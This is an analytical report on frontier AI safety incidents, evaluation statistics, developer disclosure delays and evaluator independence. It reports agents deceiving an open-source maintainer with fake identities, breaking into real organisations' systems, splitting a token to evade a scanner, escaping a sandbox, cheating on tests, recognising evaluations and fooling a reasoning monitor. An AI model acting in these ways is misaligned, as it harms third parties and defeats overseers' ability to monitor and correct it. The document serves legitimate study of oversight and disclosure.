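AISI's tests in late July included enough runs to estimate how often models take unsanctioned actions. AISI was comparing two *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an agent must complete a hacking task such as finding a protected piece of data. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and ended every run within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs from 25 to 28 July.

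In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to press a maintainer into approving the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI reviewed the transcripts with automated scans and expert readers and found that, in some runs, a mistake in its prompt had led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. But agents also went beyond the scope in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the mistake cannot be the whole explanation. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed that instruction.

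Willison called the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and missing classifiers. This is a fair criticism of AISI's precautions, and AISI accepts that its set-up partly enabled the behaviour. But these conditions don't explain why the agents stayed within bounds in the other 112 runs, which were set up the same way in both respects.

AISI's counts give the following rates of runs with at least one unsanctioned action:

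| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4–35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% |

The Wilson interval is a range calculated so that it will contain the true rate about 95% of the time. For *x* failures in *n* runs, with *p* = *x*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, its limits are:

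(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 10 failures in 122 runs this comes to (0.082 + 0.016 ± 0.051) ÷ 1.031, or about 4.5% to 14.4%.

The method assumes that every run has the same chance of failure and that no run affects another. AISI's runs probably meet neither condition. Mythos 5 failed about seven times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, and if the two had the same true rate, chance would produce a split this lopsided against Mythos 5 only about 2% of the time. The overall 8.2% is therefore an average that depends on how many times AISI ran each model. The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it left. Some of the ten failures may share an origin, which would make the true uncertainty wider than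 the formula gives.

If AISI had seen no failures in its 122 runs, the true failure rate could still have been above zero. At a true rate of *p*, the chance of 122 runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)¹²², which falls to 5% when *p* is about 2.4%. Under the *rule of three*, a shortcut for this calculation, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* after *n* runs without a failure, which here is 2.5%. (Wilson's upper limit is a little higher, at 3.1%, because the method allows for error at both ends.) The result would therefore rule out a failure rate of one in ten but not one in fifty. The five models with no failures averaged about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would have roughly a one in eight chance of completing nine runs without a failure.

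The 8.2% and 2.5% figures come from AISI's test conditions and are not failure rates for the deployed product. Customers could not buy these models in the configuration AISI tested, and most do not give an agent a hard hacking challenge, let alone one with a misleading prompt. An agent working through many steps also has far more chances to go wrong than a model in a short conversation. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other conditions, or tell when the agent understood that its actions were real.

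A clean test does not prove that a product is safe at scale. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of appearing in 122 runs, but it would occur about 100 times in a million sessions.

### Comparing one model with another

To compare models, evaluators must give them all the same tasks under the same rules. Gray Swan, a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December to make such comparisons public (Gray Swan, 2026). The company says it funds the tracker's 17 benchmarks itself. One measures *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a weakness in the task or the scoring to get credit without doing the work.

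iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, based on reporting by TechCrunch, gives cheating rates over 25 scenarios of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan must have run the scenarios more than once, since one cheat in 25 runs would already be 4%. If it ran each scenario five times, 0.8% would mean one cheat in 125 runs and 4.1% would mean about five. Chance could easily produce that difference, but it could not plausibly produce the gap between either figure and 62.8%.

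Gray Swan's own announcement gives a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models, and it lists "GPT6-Astra" rather than GPT-6.2 Astra. Without an exact model version, readers can't tell whether the lowest rate changed slightly between two versions of the results or the figures belong to different models.

A good result on one benchmark does not guarantee a good result on another. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the worst cheating rate, but two other Google models were the best at resisting prompt injection, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. *Prompt injection* tests measure whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads. Over a series of 15 attacks, the success rate was 2.3% against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, compared with 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.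 These rates depend heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, 94.3% over the series would mean about 17% for each attack.

A model's measured cheating rate also depends on the choice of tasks. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman tested older models than Gray Swan did, which may partly explain why the ranges differ. But two sets of tasks can also differ greatly in how often they lead models to cheat, so a model's rate on one is hard to generalize to the other or to everyday work.

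### When a model cheats on its test

Cheating can also ruin a measurement of something else. METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. With ReAct, METR's standard harness for comparing models, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

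METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which puts the horizon at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. This assumes the model couldn't do the task honestly, when it may have found cheating easier. Counting the attempts as successes raises the estimate above 270 hours, far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. When METR discarded the attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but several of the most informative long tasks had no data left.

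METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It also believes that the prompts in its harness and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. The choice of counting rule had also affected an earlier estimate, though by less. According to OpenAI's playbook, GPT-5.4 at first appeared to have a horizon of roughly 13 hours, which fell to about 6 after human reviewers excluded successes obtained by cheating.

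METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so it relied partly on the developer's own evidence. METR's finding about the model's conduct, based on the transcripts, was firmer than what it could conclude about the model's ability from the scores.

### Whether outside tests are good enough

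Developers can reasonably object when an outsider draws a broad conclusion from a badly designed test. In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to state which of three claims they are testing, because each needs a different set-up:

- **How capable a model is at its best.** The evaluator should use the strongest harness and budget that a capable user would reasonably choose.
- **How well the safeguards work.** The evaluator should mount the strongest credible attack within a defined budget.
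- **How models compare.** The tasks, scoring and budget should be the same for all of them.

OpenAI also wants evaluators to check for cheating, refusals, broken tasks, answers a model could have seen in training or found online, and *sandbagging*, which means deliberately performing badly.

This advice is probably not self-serving, since stronger tests would tend to make OpenAI's models look more dangerous. OpenAI's own hacking tests in July would have done poorly on the check for broken tasks. By the playbook's standard, AISI was right to turn off the classifiers, because it set out to measure capability. GAO's four tests would fail as a comparison, but GAO never presented them as one. The playbook does not settle how to judge the misbehaviour that AISI found along the way. OpenAI leaves claims about misalignment and a model's propensities to further work, and notes that a harness that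 supports longer tasks may also change which kinds of unintended behaviour appear.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on what evaluators leave out of their reports. It proposes a standard record of who the evaluators are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. Evaluators would also have to state their justifications, assumptions and limitations. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 (nothing reported) to 2 (comprehensive). The average was 1.25 for describing the scope of the tests, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for the evaluators' selection and pay. The seven reports by outsiders scored only slightly higher than the 13 by developers, averaging just under 1.0 across all categories compared with about 0.8.

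The scores measure how much a report discloses, not how good the tests were. Full disclosure would not have increased the number of trials GAO ran, but it helps readers discount a weak result. METR's June evaluation discloses more than the older reports. It lists the access METR had and explains that OpenAI had a legal right to block some of METR's conclusions.

AISI warned, after an earlier model, Mythos Preview, succeeded on one of its ranges, that the ranges are easier targets than many real networks because they have no active defenders and do not penalise a model for setting off alarms. It defends permissive testing as a way to find out what a capable attacker could do with a model.

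Models can also recognise a test. Apollo Research, another evaluator, led GPT-5.5 to understand that high scores might block its release, according to OpenAI's playbook. The model still answered correctly, but 52% of the samples contained at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control condition.

METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. It found the model's open cheating reassuring in one way, because OpenAI had noticed and shared similar incidents, so it might also catch worse behaviour. METR may worry more if future models misbehave much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators cannot check for this by testing a model before release, since they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

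## What developers report about themselves, and when

Developers already have the deep access to internal systems that METR thinks outside evaluators will need. They can search training records, transcripts of internal use and the models' written reasoning, so their reports can cover failures that no outside test would reveal. But developers also decide how hard to look, whether to publish and how long to wait. In the 2026 cases with usable dates, the public learned of a failure between under a week and about seven weeks after the developer did.

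### How long the failures stayed private

The Hugging Face incident set off many of the disclosures that followed. After OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, Anthropic began searching its own test transcripts on 23 July, found its three break-ins the next day and disclosed them on 30 July. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 4 August and explained that a model had mistaken a real website for a fictional target with the same name.

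Meta confirmed a similar case on 5 August. That week, Irregular refused to say whether any of its other clients had one, according to Martin's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026). Google, another client, did have one. After the *Wall Street Journal* found out, Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, according to Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

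Three other cases belong in the comparison. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a model that got round restrictions during internal use. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed that OpenAI's agents had been writing to a dormant German wiki. The last case involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The incident happened on 18 June, and the developer learned of it in August and the Australian government on 10 September.

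| Case (2026) | Date of failure | Developer knew | First made public by | Delay after failure | Delay after developer knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three break-ins | Earliest in April | 24 July | Anthropic, 30 July | 3–4 months for the earliest | 6 days |
| Anthropic, fourth break-in | January | August | Anthropic, September | 7–9 months | Up to 2 months |
| OpenAI, Irregular's tests | Unknown | 29 July | OpenAI, 4 August | Unknown | 6 days |
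| Meta, Irregular's tests | Unknown | Late July | Meta, 5 August | Unknown | 5–9 days |
| Google, Irregular's tests | May | Late July | *Wall Street Journal*, 18 September | 110–140 days | 49–53 days |
| OpenAI, long-running model | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI, 20 July | Unknown | At least several weeks |
| OpenAI, wiki posts | Unknown | Unknown | Nightingale Collective, 4 September | Unknown | Unknown |
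| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | Unknown | 84 days until the government knew | 10–40 days until the government knew |

The ranges for Meta and Google assume that Irregular told them between 27 July, when it heard from Anthropic, and the end of the month. Irregular says only that it notified the relevant developers in late July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dates the failures at all four companies to May. Anthropic's cases go back to January and April, so the May date is wrong for Anthropic and unreliable for Meta.

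How long a failure goes unreported depends mostly on how well the developer monitors its models, but any delay after the developer learns of it is closer to a choice. Anthropic's fourth break-in stayed private for at least seven months, chiefly because Anthropic had not noticed it, whereas Google waited about seven weeks after Irregular told it what had happened.

Some delay is reasonable, because a developer needs time to work out what its model did and to warn the victims. Anthropic contacted the organisations it had harmed three days before it published. But the quicker cases suggest that this need not take long. AISI also published within a week of detecting an incident of its own.

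### Google's reasons for saying nothing

Google told the three companies and the US federal authorities about the break-ins, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Google said it had not disclosed them publicly because no harm had resulted, according to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026). It compared the episode to a bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders who find weaknesses in its systems.

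The comparison leaves out consent, since a company that runs a bug bounty invites people to look for weaknesses and sets the rules. None of these three companies had invited Gemini, which guessed passwords until it got into one system and used credentials from a public repository to enter the other two. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security start-up Corridor, objected that the larger problem was a model going out of bounds and carrying out real attacks, whatever damage it did.

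Google also said that the model had "acted appropriately", because it stopped each time it realised that the target was real. Stopping is better than what Anthropic's Opus 4.7 did, but it is weak evidence of how the model would usually behave. Another Anthropic model stopped in the same way, but when researchers there restarted it from earlier points in the transcript, it went on attacking in most of the new runs. They concluded that the original stop may have been luck. A model with an even chance of stopping each time would stop three times in a row about one time in eight. Google did not say which version of Gemini it had tested, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment.

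### What Irregular knew

Irregular is a start-up in Tel Aviv that tests unreleased AI models for their developers. It has about 45 employees and has raised roughly $80 million, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. Working for several developers gave it information that none of them could get from their own records. By the end of July, it knew of break-ins by models from four competing companies.

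It had not discovered them itself. Anthropic says neither company knew that the test machines had a live internet connection until Anthropic's review in July. Irregular believes realistic hacking tests sometimes need internet access. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically had it.

Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, in August. It explains that a new model usually goes through thousands of simulations within 48 to 72 hours. In one scenario, the model plays a malicious employee trying to reach a company's production database. Irregular's engineers had invented the company's name without noticing that a real domain used it. The models' instructions placed the target inside the simulation, and most models stayed there, but in a handful of runs a model attacked the real domain.

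Irregular argues that these runs were hard to spot because the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity by design. It says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The difficulty is real, but the rate is less reassuring for a company that runs thousands of simulations per model. At a rate of one in 10,000, running 10,000 simulations would have about a 63% chance of producing at least one incident. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec said that Irregular should have solved the monitoring problem before offering its services.

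### What Irregular chose to publish

Irregular said it had waited to publish its post until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly, out of respect for their own processes. At that point only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had commented. Google had not, although Irregular later said that Google had known since late July. Either Irregular did not consider Google a relevant customer or its claim was wrong. A reader in August would have had no reason to suspect that a fourth company was involved.

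Irregular presented its silence as a courtesy. The post does not mention a contract or law that stopped the company from disclosing first. Irregular could have given the number of clients affected without naming them. Had it done so when Martin asked in early August, reporters would have known six weeks earlier that there was another company to find. But Irregular would have risked losing business, because its clients are the developers whose failures it would have been revealing.

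The post also describes everything as one underlying issue that began in a single scenario, and so treats the later disclosures as "not materially separate incidents". This is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic had already published. Anthropic's three incidents each came from a different scenario, and the model that uploaded a malicious package to PyPI was not confused by a company's name. The cases shared an open internet connection, but the models did different things with it.

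Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a similar objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He pointed out that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into one. He also found three explanations in the post for the clash of names: human oversight, an obscure domain that a check could easily miss, and someone registering a matching domain after the test was built. The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. Checking names again before each run would help most if the domain was registered after the test was built.

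Woodward's broader complaint was that an outsider could not disprove anything in the post, which gives no total and no dates. AISI, by comparison, had named the models, counted their actions and said when it detected them. Woodward also thought one of Irregular's assurances might mislead. Irregular said it had no evidence of a breach of a customer's systems, but its customers are the AI developers, not the organisations whose systems the models entered.

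One of The Record's criticisms is that Irregular did not reveal whether the affected third parties knew, but in the current version of the post, Irregular says it ensured they were told. It does not say when they were told or how many there were, so the statement is difficult to check.

Irregular's view of the models has also varied. Irregular says in the post that the incident revealed nothing notable about the capabilities or behaviour of any particular model, since most frontier models could easily exploit such a poorly protected site. But its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told The Indian Express that the models had made matters worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. Irregular is probably right that the break-ins were technically easy, but that doesn't settle whether a model should have attempted them, and the developers had better evidence on that question.

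### Failures that outsiders might never have found

Developers deserve credit for several of the disclosures in the table, because the failures left outsiders little or nothing to find. The clearest examples are the break-ins Anthropic disclosed, which the victims it contacted in July had not noticed. One attack did leave an outside trace, because PyPI's security systems had automatically removed the malicious package. But the model had registered its account with a disposable email address, so an investigator who found the package would have struggled to connect it with Claude.

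Anthropic's July search missed the fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's systems after failing to abort its task. SecurityWeek reports that the search overlooked a separate batch of transcripts. Anthropic came across that batch in August while collecting material for METR's independent investigation, and then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic says the wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

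No outsider could have run that search. But preparations for an outside investigation led Anthropic to the missing batch, so the fourth case is not purely a success for self-reporting. The negative result also depends on Claude's reading of Claude's transcripts, a weakness that investigators at OpenAI had faced with GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's post of 20 July describes failures that were even less visible. The model was built to work on its own for very long periods, and it kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models gave up. In one case, it was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem when a scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole string. It wrote,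 both in its reasoning and to the user, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused internal access, turned the failures into new tests and built a monitor that tracks the whole session instead of judging each action separately. In replays of earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour. They missed some less serious cases, including one where the model tried without good reason to access other OpenAI employees' computing resources. All of this happened inside the company, so the public would probably not know about it if OpenAI had not disclosed it.

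Another failure in the post did leave a public trace. OpenAI had asked the model to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and to post its results only to the company's Slack. The contest's instructions said to submit results on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox and then submitted its work on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Participants could see the clever training method but had no way of telling that the model had broken out of a sandbox to share it.

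OpenAI noticed escapes in which the model went on to announce that it had finished its task. The newsletter thezvi suggests that a model that escaped for some other reason might not announce anything, and then nobody would hear of it. Self-reports cover only what developers notice and are willing to share.

Some mistakes show up only in training records. According to a post on the community site Skool, *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of several GPT-5 models during training, against its own policy. Such grading might teach a model to write reasoning that earns good grades and hide what it is actually doing. OpenAI said it found no clear evidence of harm. An outside tester might eventually have noticed that a model's reasoning was misleading, but could not have discovered that OpenAI had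 graded it during training.

In the wiki case, by contrast, outsiders had enough evidence to force disclosure. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history and found roughly 17,000 posts. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, so the burst of activity stood out once somebody looked. OpenAI, which had access to better evidence, acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

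### Early explanations and later corrections

Publishing quickly can lead to mistakes, and Anthropic has been unusually frank about one of its own. It first judged the break-ins to be mainly an operational problem because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. It later decided that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and attributed the mistake partly to its wish to disclose promptly.

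The correction required experiments that needed access to the models. Researchers took the transcript in which Mythos 5 uploaded the package to PyPI, changed the evidence the model saw, and reran it from that point. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

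The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident, without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Mythos 5 was also more willing to acknowledge possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Measurements of the model's internal activity gave weak evidence that it was sometimes less sure it was in a simulation than it claimed.

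Anthropic then simulated the incident to test its newer models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower rate means in the real world.

Anthropic tested a monitor that checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. A human reader with only the transcript could make the same mistake, as Anthropic did in July.

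Anthropic's revised account is more credible than its first because it is based on more evidence and makes the company's models look worse. Anthropic has also released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its interpretation. But outsiders cannot repeat the measurements of internal activity from a transcript, so they still depend on Anthropic for those.

A careful self-report can also leave out the most important news, as OpenAI's July post did. OpenAI wrote that it had observed no serious circumvention of safeguards in internal use of its long-running model since restoring access several weeks earlier. On the day the post appeared, OpenAI's security staff were discovering that the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, but OpenAI did not mention this in the post. It also did not give the number of sessions that went wrong or the total number of sessions, so readers cannot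 estimate a failure rate from the post's examples.

### Why silence can pay

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate 1981 papers that customers should treat a company's silence as a bad sign, and that this pushes nearly every company to disclose even bad news. The argument assumes that the company can withhold its evidence but cannot fake it, that disclosure costs nothing, and that everyone knows the evidence exists.

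Suppose a model's safety score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and its developer has measured it. If the audience assumed that a silent developer's model was average, at 0.5, every developer with a better result would publish it. The remaining models would then average 0.25, so developers with results above 0.25 would publish too. This would repeat until every developer had a reason to publish except one with the worst possible result.

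Ronald Dye showed in 1985 why this can break down. An audience often cannot tell whether a company is hiding a bad result or has no result to share. Suppose each developer has evidence with probability *p*, and those with evidence withhold anything below a threshold *t*. Two groups are then silent:

- developers without evidence, who make up 1 − *p* of the total and whose models average ½
- developers hiding a result, who make up *pt* of the total and whose models average *t*/2

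The value that the audience infers from silence, *S*, is the average over both groups:

*S* = ((1 − *p*)/2 + *pt*²/2) ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *pt*)

A developer whose result is exactly at the threshold does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so *t* = *S*. Substituting this gives *pt*² + 2(1 − *p*)*t* − (1 − *p*) = 0, and the positive solution is:

*t* = (√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)) ÷ *p*

| Chance that the developer has evidence (*p*) | Withholds results below (*t*) | Share of silent developers who are hiding a result |
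|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

Because *v* is uniform, *t* is also the share of developers with evidence who withhold it. At *p* = 0.5, that share is 41%, and their silence looks the same as that of developers with nothing to report. As *p* rises, fewer developers have nothing to report, so a silent developer is more likely to be withholding evidence, even though a smaller share of those with evidence withhold it.

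Google's position in August resembled Dye's case. Anthropic had named Irregular on 30 July, so anyone could guess that Irregular's other clients might have had the same trouble. But Irregular would not say whether they had, and outsiders could not distinguish Google's silence from that of a company with nothing to report.

### What outside discovery changes

Now suppose that an outsider may discover the truth. The following extension is an illustration, with numbers chosen to make the effect easy to see and not estimated from real cases. It assumes that:

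- an outsider finds and publishes the model's true safety with probability *q*, whether or not the developer has evidence
- if the developer had evidence and hid it, the outsider can prove this, and the developer pays a penalty *k*
- the developer cares only about what the audience believes and about the penalty
- everyone knows *p*, *q* and *k*, and the earlier assumptions still hold

A developer that publishes gets *v*. If it stays silent, it gets *v* − *k* when an outsider catches it and *S* when nobody does, which on average is *q*(*v* − *k*) + (1 − *q*)*S*. Publishing is at least as good when:

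*v* ≥ *S* − *qk*/(1 − *q*)

With *p* = 0.5, *q* = 0.3 and *k* = 0.2, the developer subtracts about 0.09 from *S*. The audience also adjusts what it infers from silence, and the threshold settles at 0.33 instead of 0.41. The share of developers who withhold evidence, among those who have it, therefore falls from 41% to 33%.

If there is no penalty (*k* = 0), the threshold stays at 0.41, however likely discovery is. A developer loses nothing by staying silent, because it ends up with *v* if it is caught, the same as if it had published, and keeps the benefit of silence if it isn't. Outsiders still help the public by exposing 30% of the hidden results, which reduces the share that stays hidden from 41% to 29%. With the penalty, that share falls to 23%.

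The result depends on what outsiders can find. If they could uncover only evidence that a developer already had, for example through a leak, then a lack of leaks would make silence look slightly more innocent. The threshold without a penalty would then rise to 0.43, and the same penalty as before would lower it to 0.35. A modest penalty also would not end concealment. At these values of *p* and *q*, full disclosure would require a penalty of about 1.17, which is more than the difference between the safest possible model and the least safe.

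Proving concealment may be the hardest condition to meet, because an outsider has to show when the developer knew. Several of those dates are missing from the table. In Google's case, the date came from a statement Irregular made after the story broke. The researchers who found the wiki posts could establish what the agents had written, but a site's edit history does not record when OpenAI's staff learned of it.

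OpenAI's conduct after the wiki report is consistent with the theory. Within two weeks, according to A News, it released a framework for reporting such incidents and six previously undisclosed examples of misaligned behaviour. The timing does not prove that the report caused the release, since OpenAI may already have been working on the framework.

Anthropic's July disclosure fits the theory less well. The news was bad, most of the victims had not noticed, and no reporter is known to have been asking. The theory can still explain the disclosure if Anthropic expected the story to come out through Irregular or the victims once it had warned them. Anthropic may also have wanted other developers to check their own tests, as it said, or valued a reputation for openness. The theory leaves out such motives, along with legal risk, which would discourage disclosure.

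It also treats *p* as fixed, although developers can choose how hard to look for failures. A developer that never searches its transcripts has nothing to conceal, so a penalty for concealment would not affect it, even under a law that requires reports. Anthropic found its fourth break-in only because it was assembling records for METR. Had it stopped after the first search, it could have truthfully said that it knew of three.

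## What makes an evaluator independent

Outside scrutiny can lead a developer to learn more about its own models, as it did at Anthropic. But developers usually invite outside evaluators and negotiate the terms, and an evaluator that is independent in one respect may depend on the developer in another. METR, for example, takes no payment for evaluating models, but it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its June post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

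It helps to ask about each kind of dependence separately:

- Who pays for the work?
- Who chooses the evaluator and its staff?
- Who decides what the evaluator examines?
- What access does it get?
- Who can change or cut its text before publication?
- Can it publish bad news, and complain publicly if the developer withholds something?

An evaluator that funds itself and writes its entire report could still learn very little if the developer chooses what to show it.

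### Money and the choice of evaluator

Irregular relies on income from the developers it tests. METR does not, though it acknowledges on its *Featured Research* page that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens.

Access to models may affect an evaluator's independence more than money does. When Buck, who works at Redwood Research, wrote an essay on third-party assessment for the forum LessWrong, a reader compared evaluators' position to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that stayed quiet about fraud at Enron because Enron was too big a client to lose. Buck agreed that the tension was concerning, but said that Redwood mostly escaped it because it didn't depend much on official relationships with developers. An organisation that exists to evaluate unreleased models has more to lose if developers withdraw access, even if they don't pay it.

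*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, catalogues every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards and identifies the organisation that conducted each one and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 external ones, or just over two per system card. The same outside evaluators recur across developers, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate. The funding comes mainly from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is significantly more concentrated than chance would produce.

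The study can only count the links that evaluators and funders disclose, so it would omit an unannounced contract. Because developers write the system cards, it also omits evaluations they chose not to cite and those that outsiders carried out on a released product without asking, as GAO did. Concentrated funding means that a few donors could shrink the field by changing their priorities, though it does not prove that any funder influenced a result.

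Developers also choose their evaluators. Anthropic requires evaluators to be competent and independent, so they cannot hold its shares or receive its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. But Anthropic decides who meets these requirements. OpenAI goes further in many of its November agreements and approves each member of the evaluator's team, Mother Jones reports.

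An AI developer's approval of individual evaluators is not unusual, since countries that accept international nuclear inspections can object to particular inspectors, partly to protect industrial secrets. But a developer can also replace the evaluating organization with one it likes better, while those countries cannot replace the inspecting agency.

### Why developers restrict access

Developers worry that whatever they show an evaluator may leak. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, held three workshops on the problem in late 2025 with evaluators, security specialists and developers, among others. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sort the risks into seven categories:

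- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- ways round its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that continues after it should have ended

Hurel and colleagues then rate how severe each risk is for six kinds of access, which range from sending the model questions to working with its internals, its training data or the computers it runs on. The ratings are indicative and draw on expert discussion, so they reflect what informed people consider possible and don't measure how often evaluators have caused a leak. Google supported the project. The researchers don't treat the risks as grounds for refusing access, and they match them with technical, procedural and contractual precautions, some for the developer to take and some for the evaluator.

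Intellectual property is harder to protect, because some of the most useful evidence also reveals how a model works. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of log-probabilities, which record the probability a model assigned to each possible next word. They make measurements more precise, but an evaluator can also use them to work out the model's size and parts of its design. Evaluators who work for several developers could also accidentally pass know-how from one to another.

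The paper's answer is to match access to risk, using three levels:

| Level | What the evaluator can do | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers, with minimal information about the model | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Examine some of the model's internals, with substantial information | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | Examine all of the internals and retrain the model, with comprehensive information | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the results |

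A special interface can allow some of the deeper analyses without giving the evaluator the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). Other tools that protect secrets are probably still too slow or cumbersome to use reliably at scale. Restricting access also carries a risk, because an evaluator with little time and few tools is more likely to miss a dangerous capability. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

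For the most sensitive material, on-site evaluation may be more secure than remote evaluation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) points out that remote evaluation can require a developer to send credentials over the internet, and an evaluator with weak security could expose them. On site, the developer can supply the laptops, lock the rooms and log what the evaluators do.

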